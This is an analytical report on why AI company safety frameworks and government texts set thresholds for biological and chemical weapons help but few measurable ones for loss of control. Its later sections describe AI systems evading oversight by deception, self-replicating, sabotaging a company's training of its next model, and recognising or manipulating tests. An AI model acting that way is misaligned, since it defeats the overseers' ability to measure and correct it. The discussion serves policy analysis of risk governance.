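Before a company could release a level 3 model, experts had to try and fail to extract dangerous help from it. What had been examples were now required test areas, which had to "at a minimum include causes of extreme CBRN risks, and cybersecurity". Other kinds of misuse still counted in principle, but the tests did not have to cover them.

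Anthropic said it tested for the catastrophes that it thought most likely to arise first and for which it expected to be able to design reasonable tests. The second criterion concerns the tester's convenience, so it could exclude a danger that is likely to come early but is hard to test. A footnote adds that some of the CBRN areas would become more or less relevant over time, so Anthropic did not consider the category permanent. By July 2026, the policy had reached version 3.4.

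OpenAI initially assigned misuse and takeover to different teams. In an update for the UK's AI Safety Summit in autumn 2023, it described its work on aligning superintelligence, to which it had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. It expected severe risks from misuse "beyond" that challenge and was creating a new team, Preparedness, to deal with them. This supports the biosecurity account, though the separation was incomplete because Preparedness would also track whether models could replicate on their own.

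OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published on 18 December 2023, has four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI gave every model a score in each, from low to critical. For CBRN, the levels depend mainly on how much expertise the user needs.

| Level | Help the model can give with CBRN threats |
|---|---|
| Low | About as useful as a textbook or search engine |
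| Medium | Meaningfully better help for experts creating a known threat |
| High | Lets an expert develop a new threat, or meaningfully helps someone with basic training create one |
| Critical | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, meaningfully helps anyone create a known one, or completes the whole process through connected equipment without human intervention |

OpenAI could release a model only if all its scores, after safeguards, were medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if they were all high or lower. The misuse and takeover scenarios overlap in the last condition in the table. A terrorist could exploit a model that runs the whole process by itself, and such a model would also have much of the ability it needed to carry out its own attack.

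OpenAI said it chose these categories by trying to find the minimal set of "tripwires" required for "any catastrophic risk scenario we could reasonably envision". In terms of the four roles, the list as a whole is a required step, because every catastrophe OpenAI's staff could imagine would involve at least one of the four capabilities. If they were right, testing for these capabilities would cover far more than four scenarios. For example, a takeover that used a pathogen should trigger both the CBRN and the autonomy tripwires.

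The weak point is the phrase "reasonably envision". OpenAI wrote that the list was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to keep searching for "unknown unknowns". Aleksander Madry, who was building the Preparedness team, described the same arrangement to the Senate that winter, listing the four priority areas and a separate workstream for risks the company might not yet realise it should track. However, such a risk had no score, so it could not trigger the release rule until someone identified it and wrote levels for it.

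OpenAI drew the boundaries between the categories partly for convenience, explaining that it grouped risks for "operational efficiencies" and to keep the list fairly short. It later moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of subjects for further research and removed persuasion from the framework.

### "Such as by": Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, between the two company frameworks. Its central term is "dual-use foundation model". According to the text in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), this is a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, that performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The definition continues "such as by", and three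 cases follow:

- "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to make, acquire or use CBRN weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in many targets
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation"

The words "such as by" make the three cases examples, so a large model that seriously threatened public safety in a fourth way would still meet the definition. In the Order, policymakers kept a general test of serious risk and put loss of control on the same list as weapons, rather than simply replacing the general concern with the pathogen.

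The list also has mixed origins. The weapons case uses biosecurity terms, such as non-experts and barriers to entry, and does not require an AI system with aims of its own. The third case is much closer to arguments about AI takeover. Casagrande's briefing about six months earlier could have influenced the weapons case, but the timing alone does not show that it did.

The Order also gave biology special treatment outside the definition. According to an early 2024 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, the Order's most consequential provision was a duty to report on models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. That threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The Order also directed several agencies to investigate chemical and biological risks. Officials could apply the computing threshold without deciding whether a model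 posed some unnamed serious risk, so the examples with specific instructions had more practical effect than the general language around them.

President Donald Trump revoked the Order in January 2025, which removed the definition and its three examples. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a later order, number 14292, renewed one part of the biological programme, a provision that uses federal funding to promote the screening of synthetic DNA orders. The screening provision lasted longer than the general definition, perhaps because people can support DNA screening without holding any view about AI.

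The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Trump administration had cast doubt on a 2024 policy meant to make companies screen their buyers and had delayed replacing other Biden-era directives. Former officials said that at times nobody at the White House worked solely on biosecurity.

### Bletchley and Seoul

Two days after Biden signed the Order, governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. In a speech that week, Vice President Kamala Harris warned of "AI-formulated bioweapons that could endanger the lives of millions", as quoted in Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023). CNAS's *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024) reports her concern that such weapons "could endanger the very existence of humanity". The second phrase presents human misuse of AI as an extinction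 risk, so a listener could think that people who feared extinction from AI were mainly afraid of bioweapons.

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, 28 countries and the European Union distinguished two sources of substantial risk, "potential intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were "especially concerned by such risks in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology".

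"Such risks" refers to both misuse and control. Read literally, the wording means the governments were worried both that people might misuse AI in biotechnology and that AI might escape control there. It is the only text of the period that could cover both a pathogen made by a terrorist and one made by an AI system. The governments also referred to biotechnology in general and did not mention weapons. As in the Order, "such as" leaves the list open, but the phrase names only two domains for a reader to act on.

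At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe made more definite promises by signing the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to set thresholds above which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless the company reduced them sufficiently. They also agreed to explain how they chose the thresholds and to give "specific examples of situations where the models or systems would pose intolerable risk". According to the UK government, companies that had not already published a safety framework would do so before the following summit, in France.

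The commitments let each company choose its examples. Using examples is sensible, since a threshold that nobody can illustrate is probably too vague to apply, and outsiders can use the examples to check what the company means. But it also favors risks that are easy to describe and leaves out situations that nobody has thought of. A company could easily cite the novice with an AI adviser, for instance, and two published frameworks already contained versions of that scenario.

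Ministers at the same summit gave their own examples in a joint statement, which Karnofsky quotes in a note. They recognised that severe risks could come from a model able to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. This is the misuse case, since non-state actors are groups such as terrorists. The ministers left out nuclear and radiological weapons. They also recognised severe risks from models able or inclined to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or replicating without permission.

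The wording about oversight covers a model's capability and its "propensity", meaning what it tends to do. The weapons wording covers only capability, because the human attacker supplies the intention. From Anthropic's policy to the Seoul statement, loss of control appeared beside the weapons case in almost every text. People left it out more often when they quoted or summarised these texts.

### The argument over open models

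Some critics thought the weapons case served a political purpose. The dispute concerned open models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and change. A company can block a dangerous user of its own service, but it has no control over copies on other people's computers. Anthropic noted in its policy that passing the required tests might be difficult or impossible for a level 3 model with public weights. Chaudhry and Klein went further and asked for significant restrictions on releasing the weights of any model shown to be dangerous in this way.

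Semafor observed in November 2023 that people had repeatedly cited bioweapons as a reason for caution about open models, and argued that there was not yet enough evidence for the claim. Its reporter found that AI researchers rarely discussed the objections of bioweapons specialists. One such specialist, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, had interviewed scientists from the former US and Soviet weapons programmes. She stressed tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire in a laboratory and cannot easily get from written instructions. Living materials are fragile, and each stage of the work may need a different expert.

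The essay in Hyperdimensional accused a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a policy research group, of using the risk of bioweapons to support strict rules for open models while citing other papers that had no evidence of their own. It also criticized Anthropic for refusing to publish the research behind Amodei's testimony. Amodei had offered senators a private briefing instead. The secrecy has an obvious justification, since detailed evidence of what a model can teach attackers might itself help them. But it meant that the public had to take the central claim on trust while legislators considered rules that would affect thousands of developers.

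Newer evidence seemed to support the critics. In January 2024 the research organisation RAND found no statistically significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with a language model and those written with only the internet. The essay concluded that governments should control the physical stages of weapons production, for example by screening DNA orders and checking the customers of automated laboratories, because physical equipment is scarcer and easier to regulate than software. It argued that terrorists would ignore rules about software, and that enforcing such rules on everyone would mean removing data and tools that scientists worldwide use openly.

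Defenders of restrictions had several replies. A novice may need only a clear explanation of existing knowledge, which is the advantage that *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* attributes to chatbots, even if a model trained on the internet would not produce new scientific insights, as the essay argued. Casagrande told Semafor that the models were improving extremely fast and were already better at science than expected. The RAND result applied to the models of the time and could not show what later ones would do.

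Physical controls and model controls are compatible. Soice and colleagues recommended both, as did Chaudhry and Klein. Many DNA suppliers did not screen their orders in 2023, so nobody could yet rely on physical controls alone.

The strongest reason for treating open models differently is that nobody can reverse their release. If a company discovers a problem with a model on its own servers, it can add a safeguard or withdraw the model. Published weights stay available while people find better ways to use and modify them, so a model that tests as harmless at release may not stay harmless. But this argument alone would justify withholding almost anything.

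Karnofsky wrote that there is a case for not releasing a model openly if it can guide a novice to a catastrophic weapon. Even for such a model, he thought the benefits of open release might outweigh some risks that would justify tighter security for a company's private models. He left open whether a particular commitment should cover open models. His position shifts the dispute from whether open models are good or bad to what a given model can do, which makes the quality of capability tests much more important.

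## Why biological weapons suit a threshold better than general capability does

If disputes like the one over open models depend on what a given model can do, someone has to decide which abilities to test for. Companies barely explained in their first frameworks how they had chosen. That December, Karnofsky (2024) tried to give the choice a clearer basis in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, which proposed five criteria for a threshold and six capabilities that might meet them.

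### Five criteria and six capabilities

A threshold needs a plausible threat model, meaning an account of how a widely available model with the capability would add to the dangers society already faces. The safeguards should be hard to build, since a developer who can easily remove a danger should just do so. Without those safeguards, the potential damage must be very high. Karnofsky looked for a substantial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $10 billion, or a smaller but real chance of one costing more than $100 billion. The description of the capability should also help testers design the hardest test they could feasibly run. Finally, the capability should be one that might arrive fairly soon.

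The damage criterion rules out many familiar harms. If criminals used AI for large-scale fraud, for example, banks would respond to early losses by improving their detection, perhaps with the same AI, before the total became catastrophic. With a pathogen, there might be no chance to adjust, because the first successful release could be catastrophic.

Karnofsky's six candidates are the abilities to:

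- advise a non-expert on producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon
- help a state programme with moderate resources deploy far more damaging weapons of these kinds
- make professional persuasion much more cost-effective
- raise such a state's cyber operations to the level of the top intelligence services
- greatly speed up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software vulnerabilities
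- automate AI research or greatly accelerate it

General abilities "such as planning, coordination, and evasion of oversight" are not among the six. Karnofsky covers them only in a few lines at the end of a later list, "More Possible Tripwires". He worries that AI systems with these abilities could work together on large operations with unpredictable results, especially if the systems are *rogue*, meaning they seek power against people's wishes.

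Karnofsky did not score his candidates, but his descriptions suggest this comparison:

| Criterion | Advising a novice on weapons | Automating AI research | Planning and evading oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible threat model | Strong: an attacker gains an expert adviser | Fairly strong: rapid progress brings many dangers, some speculative | Weak: the dangers are hard to specify |
| Hard safeguards | Strong: reliable refusals, secure weights | Strong: security against major spy agencies, a plan for rogue AI | Strong: the science of controlling rogue AI is young |
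| Very high damage | Strong: possibly trillions of dollars | Possibly extreme, but highly debatable | Possibly extreme, but no estimate |
| Guide to a test | Strong: a harmless task of similar difficulty | Fairly strong: researchers' own tasks, the pace of progress | Weak: long technical projects test part of it |
| Early arrival | Plausible | Plausible: developers are trying to build it | Unclear: no forecast |

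The general abilities do badly on the threat model and the test, but not on the safeguards. Karnofsky names protection against rogue AI as one of three kinds of safeguard hard enough to suit an if-then commitment. The main obstacle to a threshold for these abilities is that nobody could tell when a model had crossed it.

The novice case's damage score is uncertain. Karnofsky reaches trillions of dollars by comparison with the economic losses from COVID-19, which show what a pandemic can cost but not how likely a novice is to start one. The comparison is also of little use for chemical weapons, which don't spread from person to person. Karnofsky and his collaborators roughly estimated the damage from each credible threat, with and without safeguards, but he acknowledges that nobody had yet published an in-depth analysis of any of these threats.

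### Abilities that some people already have

To keep the list short and focused on the near future, Karnofsky "mostly sticks to" abilities comparable to those of at least some humans. He asks what would happen if a model matched a certain kind of expert and anyone could run many copies of it. He also imagines the model as a remote worker who can write code and use the internet but can't do anything that requires a body. He sets these limits to avoid entirely speculative scenarios in which an AI system can affect the world in arbitrary ways. They exclude Yudkowsky's nanomachines, since no human expert can build those.

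Human experts also give testers a standard for comparison. Karnofsky cites the Nth Country Experiment, in which Lawrence Livermore Laboratory challenged new physics PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without access to classified information. Where a proposed threshold far exceeds human ability, as with the discovery of software vulnerabilities, he expresses it as a quantity measurable in principle.

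But people also plan and deceive their overseers, so this limit does not explain why those abilities are missing from the six. A better explanation is that they have no standard task. Success at fooling one auditor is weak evidence that a model could fool another, and the harm from a good plan depends on its purpose. Karnofsky also left out some capabilities because another threshold might give early warning of them. He suggests that skill at AI research could indicate general problem-solving and coordination, so a threshold for it would partly cover the concern about general capability. Skill at AI research would be a much weaker sign of whether a model was inclined to evade oversight.

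The criteria are a better explanation of why the weapons threshold lasted than of why companies adopted it. Karnofsky published them more than a year after Anthropic's first policy, and he started from four areas that nearly all earlier proposals had covered: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattack, persuasion and autonomy. He developed the list in conversations with company teams, the US and British AI Safety Institutes, and subject specialists.

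Karnofsky's marriage to Anthropic's president also gave him a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, which the paper discloses. He joined Anthropic full-time the next month. Both companies had reason to prefer narrow thresholds, because a company can keep selling a model that refuses to advise on weapons, whereas a threshold for planning might restrict its main product. But Karnofsky also included a threshold for AI research, which could be extremely expensive for them. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his 2026 defence of changes to Anthropic's policy, one critic was astonished that people could respond at length without mentioning such conflicts of interest.

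### Experts, taboos and a clear culprit

Governments also already had institutions for managing biological risks. Denmark, for example, has a Centre for Biosecurity and Biopreparedness, whose 2026 national threat assessment is the subject of Sørensen's essay *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks* (2026). The centre estimates that up to 30,000 people worldwide have virology doctorates that qualify them for advanced work with viruses. Danish law already requires researchers who develop certain techniques with both peaceful and harmful uses to ask the licensing authority whether they need a licence. An AI company can hire virologists to write its tests, and a government can ask an existing agency to check those tests. People who study rogue AI have no comparable agency or licensing system to build on.

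Biological weapons are also strongly taboo. Most governments have renounced them by treaty, and the United States shut down its own programme in 1969. Few people would publicly defend a chatbot that helps to make a biological weapon, whereas planning is one of the general capabilities that customers pay for.

The taboo covers biological weapons much more clearly than the science behind them. Sørensen reports that Anthropic's limits on biological work have frustrated many legitimate researchers and hobbyists. SpliceCraft, a program for designing small loops of DNA, can no longer use a frontier model. People who agree that a model should not help with weapons may still disagree about which ordinary biology questions it should answer.

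Lawmakers can easily describe the case in which a novice makes and releases a biological weapon and people die, because the actor, act and harm are all clear. It is much harder to write a rule about a model that plans unusually well. The model may have harmed nobody, and the same ability could help someone run a hospital or commit fraud.

In a post quoted in the LessWrong discussion, Karnofsky hoped that if-then commitments would win wide support and lead to regulation, because people can accept them without agreeing on AI timelines. Some of this happened. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that the principles behind them had informed laws in California, New York and the European Union.

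But Anthropic also said that its hope of using thresholds to create consensus about the risks mostly "did not play out in practice". It gave the example of biology, where its models passed most of the quick tests. The company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. People could agree on what to do when a model crossed the threshold and still not know whether one had.

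### Availability cascades

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) argues that this habit can spread a belief through a society. Suppose someone voices alarm about a waste dump. People who know little about the dump take the alarm as evidence and repeat it, so the next person hears it from more sources. Others have doubts but join in to avoid seeming callous. As the alarm becomes familiar, people hear fewer doubts about it. Campaigners can start this process, which the paper calls an *availability cascade*, by publicising a striking case.

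Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside more than 21,000 tons of buried chemical waste. Press reports and a residents' campaign made it a national scandal in 1978. People who questioned the evidence of illness risked being accused of helping a cover-up. In 1980 Congress responded with a law calling for $1.6 billion over five years, largely to clean up waste sites. According to Kuran and Sunstein, later studies found no abnormal health trends among the residents.

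If a cascade produced the weapons thresholds, we would expect to see a striking event near the start, people relying heavily on what others believed, and doubters gradually falling silent.

No AI-assisted attack had occurred, but there were vivid demonstrations, such as the test tubes Casagrande took to the White House. COVID-19 had also made pandemics easy to imagine. Kuran and Sunstein observe that alarm grows when people liken a new risk to a past disaster, as commentators did in comparing Love Canal to the Vietnam War. COVID-19 serves as such a comparison here, including in Karnofsky's damage estimate, but it is also evidence of what a pandemic can do.

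People did rely on one another's beliefs. Advocates repeated the result of the MIT classroom exercise without its cautions, and companies published similar thresholds with little explanation. This doesn't show that the belief was wrong. Kuran and Sunstein consider such reliance rational for people who have little information of their own, and they think campaigns of this kind often draw attention to real problems.

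The doubters, however, continued to speak out. RAND published a null result, bioweapons specialists criticised the scenario in the press, and Anthropic itself described its evidence as ambiguous. There was also little of the public pressure that moved Congress after Love Canal, since companies wrote the first thresholds voluntarily.

A smaller cascade among people who work on AI policy is more plausible. Kuran and Sunstein allow for "local" cascades within such groups, and Semafor found that AI researchers rarely discussed the specialists' objections. The long history of biosecurity doesn't rule this out. US officials were already drafting a law on hazardous waste before Love Canal became famous, and the publicity helped get it passed. The test tubes may similarly have sped up rules that biosecurity specialists already wanted.

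The availability heuristic might also explain why general capability has no threshold. In *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2009) point out that people can take excessive precautions when relevant events come to mind and fail to act when none do. In 2023 people could easily recall a pandemic, but an AI takeover had never happened.

### Movie-plot threats

The security writer Bruce Schneier is more concerned with what defenders do once a scenario has caught their attention. His essay *Beyond Security Theater* defines a *movie-plot threat* as "an overly specific attack scenario". The idea appeared earlier in *Terrorists Don't Do Movie Plots* (2005), which complained that US officials banned small blades from aircraft because the September 2001 hijackers had used them, and made passengers remove their shoes because one man had hidden a bomb in his. If a government spends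 billions protecting subways and terrorists bomb a bus, it has wasted the money. Schneier later applied the idea to "any rare risk in the news" in *Movie-Plot Threats in the Guardian*.

Schneier attributes such choices to the incentives of the people who make them. Elected officials want to do something visible, and a tunnel manager who turns off the phone signal has done his or her job even if terrorists attack another tunnel. After an attack, the public asks why nobody protected that target. Schneier would spend more on intelligence and emergency response, which help whatever terrorists do.

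If the weapons thresholds defend against a movie plot, we would expect them to cover one narrow scenario, attackers to switch to a different one, and officials to turn to other threats when the news coverage changes.

Biological thresholds are broader than Schneier's examples. They usually name no pathogen or target, so they are closer to protecting all public transport than to protecting one station. Companies have also kept them through several revisions of their policies, whereas Schneier's movie plots changed every few years with the news.

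The most serious prediction is that attackers who are blocked from one method will switch to another. Someone who can't get help with a pathogen might turn to an open model or plan a cyberattack instead. A rogue AI system might switch even more easily, because it would be looking for any plan that worked. But Schneier's argument assumes that the alternatives are about equally harmful, as attacks on a bus and a subway may be. If attackers who give up on a pandemic turn to something that kills far fewer people, blocking the pandemic still does a lot of good.

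Some evidence suggests that a specific target can draw effort away from general protection. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, worried that Anthropic's focus on a few prominent measures against the theft of model weights had led it to underinvest in the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that would help against many kinds of attack. But he also thought the policy had increased the company's overall capacity for security, which a purely theatrical measure would not do.

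### Was biology simply the largest risk?

A rival explanation, which needs neither theory, is that biology came first because it was the most dangerous kind of misuse. A pathogen can spread by itself, so a single success could kill millions. In the formula used by Anterola and colleagues, the harm from one success could be large enough for biology to dominate the total even if few people tried and most failed. That would be a good reason to put biology first even without vivid stories about it.

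Some of OpenAI's decisions support this explanation. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI puts biological and chemical weapons in one category but prioritises biological tests because of the "higher potential severity". Testers can write questions about chemistry too, so ease of testing probably does not explain this priority.

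A capability needs more than a good test to serve as a threshold, as persuasion shows. Karnofsky thought persuasion was particularly well suited to testing, since researchers could compare the cost of changing one vote with and without AI. He put it on his list even though he found the damage hard to quantify. OpenAI dropped it partly because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

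Severity is not enough to make a capability suit a threshold either. OpenAI kept long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards on a list for further research. It thought the capabilities on that list could contribute to severe harm, but said some needed more work before anyone could measure them rigorously. Nuclear weapons are on the same list, partly because nobody can fully study their development without classified information. That case is harder to interpret because nuclear material is difficult to get, which also makes an attack less likely.

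Within biology, the focus on novices raises more doubt about the expected-harm explanation. According to Sørensen, the Danish centre thinks AI gives people without professional training only a limited advantage, but gives competent actors a significant one. Aum Shinrikyo attempted at least six biological attacks between 1990 and 1995, and all of them failed despite the group's money, laboratories and trained scientists. Sørensen argues that novices dominate discussion because their case is "tractable and legible", meaning that people can build a test for it and measure how well they are preventing it. A counterargument is that novices vastly outnumber experts, so even a small gain for each could add up. Companies also consider experts, and OpenAI's higher biological threshold includes helping an expert create a new threat.

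Karnofsky himself wrote in 2026 that help for novices with chemical and biological weapons "isn't in the maximal-stakes category" that he expected his readers to care about most. His remark is consistent with the claim that biology was the largest danger for which anyone had a usable test, which is also the claim that best fits OpenAI's decisions. It is hard to reconcile with the view that this threshold marks the largest danger from AI.

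Estimates of expected harm made before the first thresholds would be the most direct evidence of why companies chose biology. If company staff had compared several dangers in 2023 and expected far more harm from biology than from the others, its vividness and ease of testing would explain much less of the choice.

Future decisions could also help distinguish these explanations. If a large laboratory study found that current models gave novices almost no advantage, companies guided by expected harm should relax their safeguards for those models, while a cascade would tend to sustain the alarm. If researchers developed a reliable test for evasion of oversight, companies that had been held back by the lack of a test should soon adopt a threshold for such evasion, while companies that mainly respond to vivid events would probably wait for a famous incident.

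OpenAI may provide an early case. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising its framework after its Astra model came close to the highest threshold for cyberattack. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had crossed that threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. Karnofsky had thought the case for very high damage was probably weaker for cyberattack than for some of his other candidates.

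## What company frameworks and laws require on CBRN and on other risks

OpenAI judged Astra against a framework it had last updated on 15 April 2025. Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy to version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, and Google updated its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) to version 3.1 in April of that year. All three companies set thresholds for help with weapons, but they are much less definite about loss of control. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York named both dangers and left the companies to write the thresholds.

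### The weapons thresholds

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use such weapons, where these could do catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team that would otherwise need one of the few hundred leading specialists could use the model instead to develop a new weapon of this kind.

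OpenAI's "High" threshold, which resembles Anthropic's lower one, covers meaningful help that lets novices create a known biological or chemical threat. Google defines its category more broadly, as the risk of models "assisting in the development, preparation, and/or execution" of a CBRN threat. Under the previous version of Google's framework, from September 2025, a model reached the threshold if it gave people with low to medium resources help that would add expected harm on a severe scale.

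The less skill the imagined attacker has, the more help the model must supply, and the later it will cross the threshold that triggers safeguards. Anthropic's example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and OpenAI's novice also has some relevant training. The participants in the MIT classroom exercise, who had no scientific background, would need more help than either. For its higher threshold, Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top programmes.

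The companies are vaguer about how much help is too much. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on a LessWrong mirror site, argues that OpenAI's threshold could refer to enabling one novice in 10,000 to make a weapon, or all of them. Karnofsky's 2024 example was more specific, suggesting a chance of success above 10 per cent. Anthropic's higher threshold is easier to picture because it describes whom the model would replace, but testers still have to judge whether the replacement would be good enough.

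"CBRN" is now a misleading name for Anthropic's and OpenAI's weapons thresholds, which cover only chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic used the term until it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Google's thresholds still include radiological and nuclear weapons.

The companies and California's law also address different amounts of harm. Anthropic's higher threshold concerns weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19. It gives no figure for the lower threshold. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, whereas California's law starts at 50. Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for the most extreme harms, and addresses California's definition in a separate document.

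The last element is what each company compares its model with. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic, for its higher threshold, uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Google instead considers what competitors have released when it decides whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. It reasons that releasing a model probably adds little risk if similar models are already public with few protections. This may be true of each release on its own, but if every company reasons this way, they will all end up with the standards of the least careful one.

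### What follows when a model crosses

OpenAI's requirements are the simplest. A model that reaches the High level must have adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the next level, Critical, must also have them during development.

Google tests a new frontier model before its first release outside the company. If the model has reached a weapons threshold, Google must judge that safeguards have reduced the risk of harm to an acceptable level before releasing it. This judgment is not required before internal use or further development. Google must also judge that the model's weights are secure enough, or that the benefits of publishing them outweigh the risks. Version 3.1 of Google's framework added a lower tier of thresholds for "significant" as opposed to "severe" risks, with proportionately lighter requirements. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October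 2026) has separate CBRN assessments for the two tiers.

Google treats the risk from a model that reaches none of the thresholds as acceptable, because such a model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to serious harm. This follows only if the thresholds cover every route to serious harm. Google drew up its critical thresholds from the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm, so a model dangerous in an unforeseen way would pass. The thresholds have become targets in the sense used earlier, because staying below them is enough for a model to be accepted. Google promises to keep looking for other kinds of risk and to update the framework if it finds any. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the lower tier but finds the governance section thin and argues that the company still relies on its own judgement with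 little external accountability.

Anthropic made the biggest change to what happens when a model reaches a threshold. Under earlier versions of its policy, it promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. The current policy lists what Anthropic plans to do separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. At the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic will at least maintain its existing protections, which include programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, controls on who can bypass the screening, and rewards for people who report jailbreaks. At the higher threshold, it will extend protections of that strength to more uses and advise policymakers on detecting the most worrying threats.

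The industry column's recommendations are more demanding. At the higher threshold, even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to extract the model's help reliably or do catastrophic harm with stolen weights. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to these recommendations unilaterally, because if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. But it promises to delay in some circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead with a model that crosses its AI-research threshold and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), identifies the commitments that hold whatever competitors do. For weapons, these are mainly to maintain safeguards that Anthropic already has.

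Karnofsky's if-then commitment required a developer to stop if it could not meet the conditions. Anthropic's version is easier to keep and therefore more believable, but it would restrain the company less when the danger has arrived and the safeguards are not ready, which is the situation people wanted such commitments for.

### Why Anthropic stopped fixing its tests in advance

Anthropic has also stopped specifying which test results count as crossing a threshold. Under its first policy, a model crossed a threshold if it completed half of a set of autonomy tasks. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced such tests with a requirement to argue from all the evidence that a model was still far enough from each threshold.

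Anthropic explained that tests chosen in advance can miss new risks and can also give warnings well before a model is dangerous. Its most accurate tests changed so often that having the board approve each one in advance had become impractical. The 2026 policy extends the same approach to safeguards, because Anthropic found fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid".

These are good reasons. A model that passes a two-year-old biology quiz may still be a poor adviser, yet a company bound by that quiz would have to treat it as dangerous. But outsiders can check whether a model scored above 50 per cent on a published test much more easily than whether a company's overall argument is sound. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It would prefer that third parties decide which developers must make such arguments and whether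 the arguments are good enough.

The new approach depends heavily on judgement, which has been difficult even for Anthropic. In February 2026, the company wrote on its policy page that ruling out its AI-research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In November, it told investors in a filing that it had met a later version of that threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A fixed test could not have given that warning, because it can only measure a model that exists, but nobody outside the company could have repeated Anthropic's assessment.

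### Loss of control without a measurable limit

A company *names* a risk when it promises to take it into account. It *sets a threshold* when it describes a level of ability and attaches a consequence to reaching it. The threshold has a *measurable limit* if two competent teams examining the same model would normally agree on whether the model had crossed it. For example, "We consider the risk that models escape control" only names a risk. "A model that copies itself to an outside computer in five of ten trials may not be released" would be a threshold with a measurable limit.

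The weapons thresholds do not fully pass this test either, because they use words such as "significantly". Anterola and colleagues tried to convert the companies' biological thresholds into a common figure for expected harm, but concluded that there was too little evidence to support one. Still, the companies describe a person, a task and a kind of weapon, so biologists know roughly what to test.

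Anthropic's 2023 policy had a similar threshold for loss of control, based on autonomy tasks. In October 2024, Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", which triggered more testing and faster preparation but did not automatically require safeguards. It had concluded that abilities at the original level were not dangerous enough to justify the stronger standard.

Anthropic's current policy covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have "extensive access to sensitive assets" and a "moderate capacity" for autonomous action and subterfuge. A system qualifies if it could plausibly carry out sabotage, such as manipulating how a company trains its next model, that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic does not say how much access is extensive, how much capacity is moderate or how plausible the sabotage must be.

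This danger is hard to test for, partly because it depends on what people let a model do as well as on the model's abilities. The same model might be harmless as a homework tutor but cross the threshold if a company let it control the company's training systems, so no test of the model alone could settle the question. Anthropic also points out, in the same part of the policy, that models may learn to recognise and manipulate tests. A low score on a test of deception is hard to interpret if the model might have deceived the testers to get it.

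Instead of setting a limit, Anthropic promises to report on its models' abilities, their tendencies and how it monitors them, and it publishes these reports every three to six months. In the misalignment section of its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues for eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It also lists ways it could be wrong, including that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A reader can learn more from such an argument than from a single score. But the company making the argument wants to use the model, and the policy does not set in advance what must happen if the argument fails.

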